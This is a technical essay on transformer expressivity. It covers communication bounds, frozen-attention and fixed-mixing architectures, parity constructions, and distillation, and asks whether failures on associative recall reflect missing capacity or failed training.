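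The proof also no longer applies with the convolution, because Alice's terms would depend on Bob's neighbouring symbols and she could not compute them alone. The repair therefore supports the idea that the plain network fails because it can't combine a key with its value before attention. But it doesn't prove that the plain network lacked the capacity, because the convolution may also have made a solution easier to find.

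### Whether the bound applies at the trained size

Theorists often state such bounds only for growing inputs. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), for example, reports that a single-layer transformer cannot compute induction heads if its size grows more slowly than the sequence length. Experimenters train models of particular sizes, so they need the bound's constant to apply it.

Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, supply one for recall. They put Alice's message at no more than $3hwp$ bits. With $k$ pairs and $V$ possible values she has to convey $k\log_2 V$ bits, so a network that always answers correctly needs

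$$h\,w\,p\;\ge\;\tfrac13\,k\log_2 V.$$

Hampe and colleagues state the result for as many pairs as there are tokens in the vocabulary, but the same count also works for fewer pairs. The table applies it to their training runs and those of Okpekpe and Orvieto, assuming one head and 32 bits per number.

| Experiment | Pairs | Possible values | Required $hwp$ | Smallest width allowed | Widths trained |
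|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okpekpe and Orvieto | 64 | 8,192 | 277 | 9 | 64 to 2,048 |
| Hampe and colleagues, small | 10 | 20 | 14 | 1 | 4 to 32 |
| Hampe and colleagues, large | 100 | 1,000 | 332 | 11 | 4 to 32 |

The bound does not rule out any of the widths that Okpekpe and Orvieto trained. It would rule out a width of 64 only if their sequences had at least 473 pairs, and a width of 2,048 only if they had more than 15,000. The theorem therefore does not explain the score of 2%.

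Hampe and colleagues' networks became more accurate on the small task as width increased, levelling off at 21.71%. Always returning the most common value scores about 21.8% if the values are drawn uniformly, so the networks probably learned only to do that. The bound allows a perfect score at every width tested, so it does not explain this failure either.

On the large task, the bound rules out a perfect score at widths 4 and 8 but not at 16 and 32. Accuracy was between 0.45% and 0.58% at all four widths, so the scores alone don't show which widths the bound rules out. All four scores are below the 1% expected from picking one of the 100 values present at random.

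Hampe and colleagues also tested an easier version in which each key shares a position with its value. One layer of width 4 is provably enough for this version if attention can concentrate almost entirely on the best match. The trained networks of width 4 still scored roughly at chance, while those of width 16 and 32 scored above 99%. So their training procedure could fail to find a solution even at a width where one exists.

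Even where a bound applies, a large enough transformer can usually still do the task. Hampe and colleagues constructed a one-layer softmax transformer that solves the harder version, with keys and values in separate positions. Each input position gets its own coordinate, so one attention step can copy the whole sequence into the final vector, and feedforward layers then look up the answer. The width must grow with the input length. Okpekpe and Orvieto's network, at width 2,048, had room for all 512 tokens of its longest sequences, but it had only one ordinary MLP for the lookup. The construction may need more than that, so it does not show that their network had the capacity.

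The communication bound also concerns networks that are right on every input. A network below the bound might still answer most inputs correctly, so the theorem alone does not imply a score near chance. The symmetry proof is stronger here because it limits the average score.

Some other proofs need no assumption about precision. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) covers one-layer transformers on tasks such as recognising palindromes and applying a function twice. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) also drop the assumption about width. They prove that one attention layer with $k$ heads and no MLP cannot perform induction with $k+1$ hops, or compute the parity of $k+1$ bits, at any width or precision. For yes-or-no answers, a width beyond $2k+1$ adds nothing to what the layer can compute.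 With a single head, the limit on induction starts at two hops, so it does not cover ordinary associative recall, which takes one.

An exact bound is much easier to compare with an experiment. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* proves an exact limit of $3^L$ links for a simplified $L$-layer transformer with non-negative weights. For any such weights, the network fails on some graph that contains two connected points $3^L+1$ links apart. Trained two-layer and three-layer versions were at least 99% accurate only on pairs of points up to 9 and 27 links apart, respectively, which matches the theorem's limit.

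## How can one show that an ablated transformer could do the task?

A single setting of the weights that performs the task proves capacity, no matter how it was found. When every ordinary training run has failed, one can instead prove a theorem that suitable weights exist, write the weights by hand, or train a network to do the task by imitating another network (distillation). The result applies to the ablated network only if the weights leave its frozen parts unchanged and fit its size, position encoding and numerical precision.

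### Universal approximation with frozen queries and keys

Dong and colleagues give an existence theorem for Frozen-QK. One layer of attention and an MLP, with queries and keys frozen at random values, can approximate any continuous causal function to any accuracy if the inputs come from a bounded region. A function is causal if its output at each position depends only on the inputs at that position and earlier ones.

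The proof fixes the length of the sequence and treats every attention head as a random feature, a function of the input that training cannot change. The feature of head $i$ is

$$g_i(h)=h\,A_i(h),$$

where $h$ holds the input vectors and $A_i(h)$ holds the attention weights that the frozen matrices produce for them. Training decides only how to combine the features. Dong and colleagues then use two earlier theorems. Yun and co-authors (2020) had shown that transformers with freely chosen weights are universal approximators. Neufeld and Schmocker (2023) had shown how to carry such a result over from chosen features to randomly drawn ones, given enough draws. The trainable value matrices and the MLP can only add to what the features do, so Dong and colleagues conclude that the whole layer is universal too.

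The argument as printed has gaps. Chiang and Cholak (2022) point out in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that the transformers of Yun and co-authors have a number of layers that grows exponentially with the length of the input, while the features here come from a single layer. Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so every feature equals $h_1$ there, and no weighted sum of features can even compute its square. The formula for $g_i$ also contains no position encoding, so at the last position the features treat the earlier tokens as a bag of words, which rules out recall for the reason given in the previous section. The features alone are therefore not universal, and the theorem has to rely on the MLP and on a position encoding.

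For a finite vocabulary and a fixed length, a direct argument closes these gaps. Suppose all the tokens and positions have linearly independent vectors, which requires a width of at least the number of tokens plus the number of positions. Any two different inputs differ at some position, and some query and key matrices make the last position attend almost entirely to that position. With those matrices and a suitable value matrix, the head's outputs for the two inputs differ. The outputs are analytic functions of the matrices, so randomly drawn matrices give the two inputs the same output with probability zero. One frozen head therefore gives every input its own vector, and a large enough MLP can map each vector to the right answer.

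The weakness of this argument is the size of the MLP it requires. A retrieval sequence with 30 pairs can take more than $10^{126}$ forms, and no one could build an MLP that stored an answer for each. Dong and colleagues' theorem has a similar limit because it puts no bound on the number of heads, whereas the network they trained on retrieval had four. *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) also leaves open how many heads and how much width its construction needs. Sanford and colleagues' communication bound applies to any single layer, frozen or not, so for one layer to do recall, the number of heads, the width or the precision must grow with the input.

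*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) is more explicit, but covers a heavily simplified model. It freezes a whole one-layer attention network at random values and chooses only a soft prompt, a set of extra vectors placed alongside the input. A softmax head returns an average that gives more weight to closer matches, and the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical statistical method, predicts unknown values in the same way. The right prompt makes the random head imitate this estimator. Finding that prompt only requires solving a system of linear equations, which has a solution for almost every draw of Gaussian weights. The prompt depends on the weights drawn, so the experimenter must recompute it for each random seed.

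### A construction for Frozen-QK at the trained size

For associative recall, one can say quite concretely what the trainable weights of Frozen-QK should be. The construction below is original, and it is calculated rather than measured on a running model. It uses the model size from Dong and colleagues' retrieval comparison, with two layers, a width of $n=1{,}024$ and four heads, so each head has dimension $d=256$.

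Give each token a random unit vector $e$. The two layers are to form an induction head, in which the first layer records each key at the position of its value. Let $B$ again be the frozen product $W_Q^\top W_K$, here for the head in the second layer. If the record were simply the key's vector $e_k$, the score would be $e_q^\top B\,e_k$, which is a random number whether or not the query $q$ equals the key $k$. The first head should therefore write $B^+e_k$ instead, where $B^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $B$, the matrix that undoes $B$ as far as possible. The score then becomes

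$$e_q^\top B\,B^+e_k=e_q^\top P\,e_k.$$

The matrix $P$ is a projection, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in a certain 256-dimensional subspace and drops the rest. For a matching key, the score is the squared length of what remains of a unit vector, about $d/n=0.25$. For a different key the average score is zero and its standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{n}=\frac{16}{1024}\approx0.016.$$

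A match therefore stands 16 standard deviations above the mismatches.

The first head can write such a record because its value matrix is trainable. The pseudo-inverse has rank 256, so one head of dimension 256 can apply it, assuming the usual output matrix after the heads. Attention divides each score by $\sqrt{256}=16$ before the softmax. If the value matrix also scales the record up by a factor of 640, a match enters the softmax with a score of 10, and the scores of mismatches vary by about 0.6. With 60 other positions in view, the matching position receives more than 99% of the attention. The head then copies the value at that position.

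The same trick can produce the first layer's head, whose queries and keys are frozen too. Let $B_1$ be its frozen product, draw a random unit vector $a_i$ for every position, and train the position vectors to be

$$p_i=a_i+B_1^+a_{i+1}.$$

When position $i$ attends to position $i-1$, the attention score contains the term $a_i^\top B_1B_1^+a_i\approx0.25$. The remaining terms are random, and if the entries of the frozen matrices have variance $1/1{,}024$, these terms raise the standard deviation from 0.016 to about 0.027. The previous position is therefore still easy to distinguish.

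This calculation simplifies the real model in several ways. It assumes trainable position vectors, but Frozen-QK uses rotary encoding, under which a single pseudo-inverse no longer fits every pair. It ignores the normalisation steps, which limit how large a record can be relative to the rest of the vector. It also assumes each position holds only what the match needs, although the skip connections carry the other vectors along and add noise. To turn the sketch into an existence proof, someone would have to load the weights into the full model and measure its accuracy.

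Ordinary training had already shown that Frozen-QK can do retrieval. The construction explains why four frozen heads can be enough, whereas the universal theorem allows any number. The construction breaks down at width 16 with four heads, where mismatch scores vary by 0.125 and a match still scores 0.25, which is too close when there are 30 keys. But a construction that fails at some size doesn't show that a network of that size lacks the capacity, just as a failed training run doesn't. The network might still do better, because training can arrange the token vectors more favourably than a random draw does.

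### Programs compiled into weights

Setting weights by hand is laborious for longer algorithms, so researchers have written compilers that do it. RASP, introduced by Weiss and co-authors in 2021, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One operation averages over a chosen set of positions, as attention does, and others act on each position separately, as an MLP does.

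Chiang and Cholak give two reasons why a RASP program does not by itself provide a transformer's weights. First, RASP attends evenly to the chosen positions and ignores the others completely, while a softmax gives every visible position some attention. Second, the original RASP compiler inserts each position-wise operation directly into the network, without finding MLP weights that compute it. Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues (2023), does produce the weight matrices of a transformer that one can run.

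Shaw and colleagues (2024) designed a related language and compiler, ALTA, partly to study algorithms that transformers can express but do not learn. Because a compiled program supplies the correct intermediate steps as well as the answer, experimenters can train one network on those steps and another on answers alone. If only the first learns the algorithm, the second one's failure came from training.

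Compilers normally choose the query and key matrices freely, but Frozen-QK fixes them. A compiled recall program therefore shows that Frozen-QK could do the task only if trainable weights can produce the same effect through the frozen matrices. The pseudo-inverse above supplies those weights. MixiT cannot produce the compiler's attention patterns at all, so a proof for it needs a different algorithm, such as the construction in the next section.

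### Parity: a working solution that training did not find

Parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones, has become the standard example of a gap between capacity and trainability. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ changes a transformer encoder's output by at most order $1/n$. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so on long strings the outputs for odd and even must lie close together. The network may still classify every string correctly, but its confidence falls as the strings get longer, and its loss approaches one bit per string, the same as for random guessing.

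Chiang and Cholak then wrote down the weights of a two-layer encoder that is always right. Let $k$ be the number of ones. The first layer attends equally to all positions, which gives it the fraction $k/n$. The position encoding supplies $i/n$ at position $i$. The MLP compares the two and marks the one position where $i=k$. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones, and the network subtracts what they find. For even $n$ the output is

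$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the heads prefer their positions. The output is positive exactly when $k$ is odd. Chiang and Cholak programmed this network and found it perfect on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

The output is tiny, as Hahn's result requires. With $n=100$ and $c=1$ it is about 0.00015, so the network assigns the right answer a probability of 50.004%. The network therefore has the capacity for parity if the criterion is accuracy, but not if it is low loss. Multiplying the output by a large constant fixes this for any fixed maximum length. Chiang and Cholak found a fix for all lengths using layer normalisation, which rescales small differences to a standard size. Practical versions add a small constant to prevent division by zero, and with that constant the fix becomes less effective as strings get longer.

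Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encoding as the constructed network, but these did not learn parity, and many other settings failed too. To see why, they started from the constructed solution and varied only the weight that computes $k/n$, whose correct value is 1. If a string contains 50 ones and the weight is 2% too large, the network marks position 51 instead of 50 and gives the opposite answer. For strings with other counts, the answer flips at other values of the weight, so the loss oscillates rapidly on either side of 1 and its slope gives little indication of where the solution lies.

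The existence proof does not quite cover the trained networks, which had layer normalisation and a width of 16. The construction uses nine dimensions, but with layer normalisation it needs each value together with its negative, which makes 18. A more compact solution may well exist, and the other settings tested make width an unlikely cause of the failure, but in principle a mismatch of two dimensions can invalidate the argument.

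These constructions make failed training the more plausible explanation for the parity failure Altabaa and colleagues reported, but they would establish this only for a network of the same design and size.

### Why training misses it

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that the oscillation is not specific to one construction. They use average sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that alter the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. Parity has the highest possible value, $n$, because changing any bit alters the answer. Deciding whether ones are in the majority has a value of about $\sqrt n$, since changing one bit can alter the answer only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. Reading off the first bit has a value of 1.

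Take a transformer $T_\theta$ that answers $+1$ or $-1$ and add a random vector $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ to its weights. If the width $w$ is more than 12 times the number of layers $L$, then

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\;\mathbb E\bigl(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\bigr)^2\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{s_n}{n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(w)},$$

where $s_n$ is the average sensitivity and the last term shrinks exponentially with width. For parity, $s_n/n=1$. A squared difference of 1 is what results when every answer of $+1$ or $-1$ drops to 0, a complete loss of information. The limits come in a particular order: however small the change to the weights, it ruins the network's answers on long enough strings. Every solution for parity therefore sits in a very narrow valley of the loss. For reading the first bit, $s_n/n$ goes to zero and the theorem predicts no such valley.

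Hahn and Rofin trained encoders on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts per task and length. The valleys became steadily narrower with length for parity, but stayed far wider and changed little for three less sensitive tasks. At 25 bits, they analysed 39 runs that had converged on parity. In those runs, the valley became much narrower just as the loss suddenly dropped. So ordinary training can find parity solutions on short strings, and claims that transformers cannot learn parity should specify the string length. Because Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that did not converge, we can't infer from the 39 successes how often training works.

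Letting the network output intermediate results also removes the difficulty. If it outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends on only the previous result and one new bit. With this change, the valleys stayed wide even for strings of about 300 bits.

The theorem describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes through it. It concerns encoders, functions with a single output, and the limit of very long strings. Altabaa and colleagues note that it applies only to yes-or-no functions of uniformly random bits. It does not directly predict results for recall, where the tokens come from a large vocabulary and the answer is one of many values.

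Two papers from 2026 take the parity question further. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, ask how much of the space of weights belongs to functions like parity. They count the strings on which no single change alters the answer. Parity has none. For layer normalisation without the small constant, they prove that a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has at least

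$$N^{\frac{w-1}{2L}-5}$$

such strings once the length $N$ is large enough. The weights that compute parity for long inputs therefore occupy zero volume, and a random start will miss them.

They call such functions provably unlearnable, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports if "learning" has its usual sense. The weights that solve a linear regression exactly can also be a single point with zero volume, yet gradient descent gets as close to it as needed. Parity is harder because getting close is not enough on long strings. But the class also includes reading off the first bit, which transformers learn easily in experiments at ordinary lengths. The theorem may also apply only to long strings. For two layers and a width of 512, the expression above is $N^{122.75}$, which exceeds the total number of strings, $2^N$, until $N$ reaches about 1,265, so the result can't apply to such a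 network on shorter inputs.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity with ordinary softmax attention, no layer normalisation, and a position encoding that depends only on the position. It works with or without a causal mask. Earlier constructions all used something that practical transformers lack, such as a position encoding that depends on the total length, attention that picks out positions exactly, or layer normalisation without its small constant. The new construction makes missing capacity a still less likely reason why deeper transformers fail on parity.

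Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that a single layer cannot compute parity as the input grows if the number of heads and the width stay constant. Each head's output is a ratio of two linear functions of the input bits, and a fixed number of polynomial comparisons determines the answer. The average sensitivity of such a function grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt n$, while that of parity is $n$. This result is compatible with Dong and colleagues' universal theorem for one layer, which fixes the input length and allows any number of heads.

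### SpamLang and the size of the vocabulary

Training can miss simple solutions as well as intricate ones like those for parity. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports such a failure on SpamLang, a toy language in which each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated to the end. After the first symbol, the network only has to output the one it has just read.

Godey and Artzi prove that, for any vocabulary, a transformer of width two can in principle give the right next token a probability as close to 1 as desired. At the width they used, 576, a solution doesn't need unusual precision. Each symbol can have a random unit vector that serves as both its embedding and its unembedding, and the skip connections can carry this vector through unchanged. The right symbol then scores 1, and the wrong ones vary around 0 by about 0.04. Multiplying these scores by 20 gives the right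 symbol a probability above 99.9%, even among 131,072 symbols.

Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with 106 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 41 million tokens of SpamLang. With small vocabularies, it learned the language at most learning rates. As the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols, the network became more sensitive to high learning rates, and eventually no rate in the tested range led to proper convergence. In sampled text, the model with 16,384 symbols correctly repeated its first symbol, but the model with 131,072 soon switched to other symbols.

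Narrow valleys are a poor explanation here, because small errors in the hand-set weights would barely affect the scores. Godey and Artzi attribute the failure to the final matrix. The error at each position consists of one number per symbol, but it reaches the rest of the network through a matrix of rank 576, which removes any part of the error outside 576 directions. In trained language models from five families, they found that this step removed 95–99% of the error signal's size.

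The SpamLang experiment alone does not establish that cause. Because the number of training tokens was fixed, a symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary and only about 300 times in the largest. Fewer examples per symbol could slow learning even if no error signal were lost. Godey and Artzi avoided this problem in a second experiment by keeping the vocabulary constant. They trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters with the same design except for the rank of the final matrix, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed only about a sixteenth of the training tokens to match the lowest-rank model's final loss. But a low rank also restricts which probabilities a model can assign to ordinary text, so part of that gap may reflect capacity.

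Whatever the cause, SpamLang is a warning for ablation studies. The failure persisted across a search over learning rates and worsened steadily as the task grew, which many readers would take as a sign of missing capacity.

### Distillation from a working network

Distillation still uses training, but it gives the ablated network more to learn from. Training normally provides only the correct answer to each example. In distillation on outputs, the ablated network (the student) learns to reproduce the scores that a working network (the teacher) gives to all possible answers. These scores show which wrong answers the teacher scores nearly as high as the correct one.

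In layer-by-layer distillation, the experimenter records the inputs and outputs of each layer of the teacher, then trains the matching layer of the student to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Each layer has its own target, so no error signal has to travel through the whole network. Afterwards the experimenter joins the layers and usually trains them together for a while, because each layer now receives the slightly wrong output of the one before.

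If the finished student performs the task on fresh inputs, it proves capacity as well as any other successful run would. But the student must have exactly the same architecture as the ablated network. If a converted model keeps a few of the teacher's attention layers or has a larger MLP, its success doesn't show that the ablated network could do the task.

In the best-known early example, *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2014) trained shallow networks to imitate the outputs of deep ones. The shallow networks reached accuracies that only deep networks had reached before, in some cases with the same number of parameters. At least part of the earlier gap in accuracy therefore came from how the shallow networks had been trained.

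Bozic and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to attention in *Rethinking Attention*, replacing attention layers in a translation transformer with feed-forward networks trained to reproduce the original layers' outputs. This worked well for the layers in which a sentence attends to itself, but much less well for those that connect the translation to the source sentence. The replacements read a whole sentence at once through nonlinear units, so how they combine positions can still depend on the input. Their success is therefore weak evidence about fixed mixing. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) converted large pretrained language models to linear attention, which needs less computation because it summarises earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. The converted models kept most of their quality, but linear attention also depends on the input, so this result is weak evidence about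 fixed mixing too.

For a simple class of teachers there is even a proof that imitation succeeds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher* *Models*, study a one-layer student whose attention depends only on positions, never on the tokens there. The teacher computes

$$f^*(X)=\sigma(V^*XS^*),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the input vectors, $V^*$ transforms each of them, $\sigma$ is a simple activation function, and $S^*$ averages over the same $K$ positions for every input. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient descent recovers both $V^*$ and $S^*$, with an excess loss that shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ steps. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. It establishes capacity and trainability together, which existence theorems don't do.

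But the student in this proof can learn its mixing weights, while MixiT's stay random. The teacher also reads from the same positions every time, so it cannot do recall. The theorem therefore does not show whether a network with fixed mixing could learn retrieval from a teacher with an induction head.

A failed distillation attempt leaves the question of capacity open, because the student's training can also fail. Layer-by-layer targets can also require more than the task does. If the teacher uses an induction head, a student with fixed mixing may be unable to reproduce the teacher's intermediate vectors. It could still give the same final answers, for example by collecting all the pairs in one vector and using its MLPs for the lookup. Training it to copy the teacher's intermediate vectors could even steer it away from that solution.

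## Can a transformer with fixed token mixing do associative recall?

A transformer with fixed token mixing and MLPs can in principle do associative recall if it is large enough. MixiT scored no better than guessing on retrieval, and Dong and colleagues argue theoretically that it had to fail. Their argument leaves out the MLPs, so it doesn't show that MixiT lacked the capacity or that better training could not help.

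### The linearity argument

The universality proof for Frozen-QK gives each head a feature $g_i(h)=h\,A_i(h)$, which is nonlinear because the attention weights $A_i(h)$ depend on the input $h$. In MixiT, the weights are a constant matrix $M$, so the feature $hM$ is linear. Dong and colleagues conclude that MixiT cannot approximate nonlinear functions, including the one an induction head computes.

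For a network without MLPs they are right, and four short inputs are enough to show it.

| Pairs | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| K 3 B 8 | K | 3 |
| B 3 K 8 | K | 8 |
| K 3 B 8 | B | 8 |
| B 3 K 8 | B | 3 |

Let $D$ be the network's score for 3 minus its score for 8. In a linear network each position adds its own term to $D$, whatever the other positions hold. The pairs therefore contribute $a_1$ or $a_2$, depending on their order, and the query contributes $b_K$ or $b_B$. The four correct answers require

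$$a_1+b_K>0,\qquad a_2+b_K<0,\qquad a_1+b_B<0,\qquad a_2+b_B>0.$$

The first and last conditions together require $a_1+a_2+b_K+b_B$ to be positive, while the middle two require the same sum to be negative. So a linear network must get at least one of the four inputs wrong.

MixiT is nonlinear because an MLP follows the mixing step in every layer. After mixing, the vector at the query position contains information about both the pairs and the query, and the MLP can respond to the combination. The theorem for Frozen-QK also covers an attention layer together with an MLP, so a fair comparison must include MixiT's MLPs.

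With a finite vocabulary and a fixed length, one mixing step and one MLP can compute any function of the input. The argument is much the same as for a frozen attention head, except that random mixing coefficients, rather than random queries and keys, give every input its own vector for the MLP to read. For inputs that vary continuously, Dong and colleagues' conclusion does hold for a single layer of fixed width, but for a different reason: a linear map cannot pack many vectors into one vector of the same width without losing information.

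### A construction with one coordinate per symbol

An MLP that stored an answer for every possible input would be impossibly large, as in the Frozen-QK case. A much smaller MLP can do recall by computing the queried key's position. The construction below is original, and nobody has tested it on a running model.

Give every symbol its own coordinate, so that a token's vector has a 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Let $c_j$ be the fixed coefficient with which position $j$ enters the sum at the query position. If a symbol occurs once, at position $j$, its coordinate in the sum is $c_j$. Random coefficients all differ, so this number reveals the symbol's position. For the input K 3 B 8 T 5 M 1 and the query T at position 9, the coordinates are:

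| K | 3 | B | 8 | T | 5 | M | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $c_4$ | $c_5+c_9$ | $c_6$ | $c_7$ | $c_8$ |

The first layer's MLP maps the sum $c_5+c_9$ in T's coordinate to $c_6$, the coefficient of the next position. The second layer's value matrix is zero, so it mixes nothing, and its skip connection carries the vector through. Its MLP compares $c_6$ with the coordinate of every value and outputs the value whose coordinate matches, which is 5.

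Both MLPs need a way to test whether two numbers are equal. Three hidden units can do this. Let $r(u)$ equal $u$ when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise, as in a common type of hidden unit called ReLU. Then

$$t(u)=\frac{r(u+\delta)-2\,r(u)+r(u-\delta)}{\delta}$$

equals 1 when $u=0$ and 0 whenever $u$ is at least $\delta$ away from zero.

The construction assumes that the queried key and its value each occur only once among the pairs. If a value occurs twice, its coordinate is the sum of two coefficients and matches neither. Dong and colleagues describe drawing keys and values independently, from about 128 and 127 symbols respectively. With 1 to 30 pairs, the assumption then holds in about 80% of sequences, so the construction would score roughly 80% on their task, compared with about 11% for the trained MixiT.

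It also needs precise numbers. MixiT's coefficients for other positions are typically about 0.004, and the closest two of thirty such coefficients usually differ by only about 0.00001. 32-bit numbers can represent this difference. But T's coordinate also includes $c_9$, which is close to 1, and in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. Rounding to bfloat16 would therefore erase $c_5$. Even with 32 bits, the equality tests must amplify differences by a factor of around 100,000, so a slight error in the weights could make the answer wrong. As with parity, such a solution may be very hard for training to find.

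More heads could make the positions easier to tell apart, since each head gives every position another number. Dong and colleagues found that MixiT's accuracy on balanced parentheses rose from 77.93% with 4 heads to 91.83% with 256, but its accuracy on Yelp reviews stayed the same.

Finally, the construction ignores normalisation and uses ReLU units, whereas the MLPs of Dong and colleagues multiply two transformed copies of their input together.

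### Counting the hidden units

In the two-layer version, the first MLP has to check for every key at every position where a key can appear. With exactly 30 pairs, this takes 128 keys × 30 positions × 3 units = 11,520 hidden units. The second MLP needs only 381, three for each value.

If the number of pairs varies, so does the query's position, and each query position has its own set of coefficients. The MLP can use the position vectors to determine which set applies, but it needs tests for every set. A sequence with n pairs has n key positions, so lengths from 1 to 30 pairs give 1 + 2 + ... + 30 = 465 cases.

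A third layer makes most of these units unnecessary. MixiT gives a position's own vector a weight close to 1, so the queried key's coordinate is the only one near 1, and the first MLP can pick it out with one unit per key. The second MLP then tests a single number against the 465 cases, and the third finds the matching value.

| Version | First MLP | Second MLP | Third MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, always 30 pairs | 11,520 | 381 | |
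| Two layers, 1 to 30 pairs | 178,560 | 381 | |
| Three layers, 1 to 30 pairs | 128 | 1,395 | 381 |

The networks of width 1,024 that Dong and colleagues trained have 4,096 hidden units in each MLP. Their two-layer MixiT is therefore too small for the two-layer construction, although a smaller construction may exist. The three-layer construction would fit, because it needs about 255 coordinates for the tokens, another 255 for the mixed sum and a few dozen for positions and intermediate results, well below the 1,024 available.

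Dong and colleagues also tried networks with four and eight layers when they searched for the best retrieval settings, and they still selected two layers for MixiT. If the construction works in the full model, those deeper networks had the capacity to answer most retrieval questions, but training did not find that solution. As with the sketch for Frozen-QK, only a test in the full model could confirm this.

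### A minimum size for fixed mixing

Fixed mixing does limit associative recall, as a counting argument like the one about Alice and Bob can show. Suppose a sequence contains $k$ pairs followed by a query, and a causal mask hides the query from the earlier positions. The vectors at those positions then do not depend on the query in any layer. With fixed mixing, neither does the sum they send to the query position. In a network with $L$ layers and width $w$, all information about the pairs must therefore reach the query position through $Lw$ numbers, which are the same whichever key is queried.

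They must therefore contain all the values at once. If each number has $p$ bits and there are $V$ possible values, a network that always answers correctly needs

$$L\,w\,p\;\ge\;k\log_2 V.$$

So at a fixed depth and precision, the width must grow in proportion to the number of pairs, no matter how large the MLPs are. A transformer with two layers of input-dependent attention avoids this requirement because the query determines which position contributes most to the sum.

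For the retrieval task, the values of 30 pairs amount to about 210 bits. Two layers of width 1,024 can pass on 65,536 bits at 32-bit precision, so the bound is far from ruling out the MixiT that Dong and colleagues trained. They also report that MixiT's accuracy fell quickly as the maximum number of pairs rose. A size limit could cause this decline, but so could guessing, which also becomes less accurate with more pairs.

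The bound depends on the causal mask. Without the mask, token mixing could carry the query's vector to each pair, and the MLP there could then compare the pair's key with the query.

### Gated convolutions in Zoology

The best-known study of recall under fixed mixing concerns convolutions rather than random matrices. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, compared attention with gated convolutions, which were then a popular way to make language models cheaper on long inputs. A convolution combines earlier positions with weights that depend only on their distance, so its mixing is fixed, but training chooses the weights. A gate then multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a transformed copy of the current position's vector. Arora and colleagues put both steps into a minimal layer called BaseConv,

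$$y=(uW+b_1)\odot(f*u+b_2),$$

where $u$ holds the input vectors, $f$ is the learned filter of the convolution, $W$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are also trainable, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. They prove that BaseConv can simulate the whole class of gated convolutions, including the published architectures H3, Hyena and RWKV, with only modest overhead.

Earlier tests of recall used a single query at a fixed position and fewer symbols than the network had dimensions. Gated convolutions solved those tests but were worse than attention at recalling information in real text. Arora and colleagues therefore introduced multi-query associative recall (MQAR). At each position $i$, if the same token occurred at an earlier position $j$, the network must output the token at $j+1$. For example, after the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, the queries A, C, F, E and B have the answers 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

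Their theorems describe networks that can do this for a vocabulary of $c$ symbols and a sequence of length $N$.

| Mixing | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | order $c^2$ | constant |
| BaseConv with fixed filters | about $N\log c$ | grows slowly, as a power of $\log N$ |
| BaseConv with input-dependent filters | order $tNc$ | constant |

The fixed-filter network implements an algorithm that searches many stretches of the sequence in parallel. It differs from the attention network mainly in parameter count, since only attention needs a number of parameters that does not depend on $N$. In the last row, $t$ is the number of different distances between queries and their matching keys. For example, if a query always stands ten positions after its key, one filter with a spike at distance ten retrieves the right information. When the distances change from input to input, a network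 that computes its filters from the input can move the spikes to match.

Arora and colleagues cite the fixed-filter theorem as evidence that gated convolutions need more width as sequences grow. But the theorem only shows that a certain size is sufficient, so it does not rule out a smaller network. The counting bound does establish a minimum size. It also applies to gated convolutions, because their filters are the same for every query and the gate acts only after the sum is computed.

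The researchers trained two-layer models with a vocabulary of 8,192 on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. They tried four learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 for each architecture and reported the best test accuracy. Attention with a width of 64 solved the task at every sequence length. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length. When the researchers programmed the filters to spike at the distance between matching tokens, BaseConv needed an almost constant width. Finding these distances by comparing the sequence with shifted copies of itself also helped, though less.

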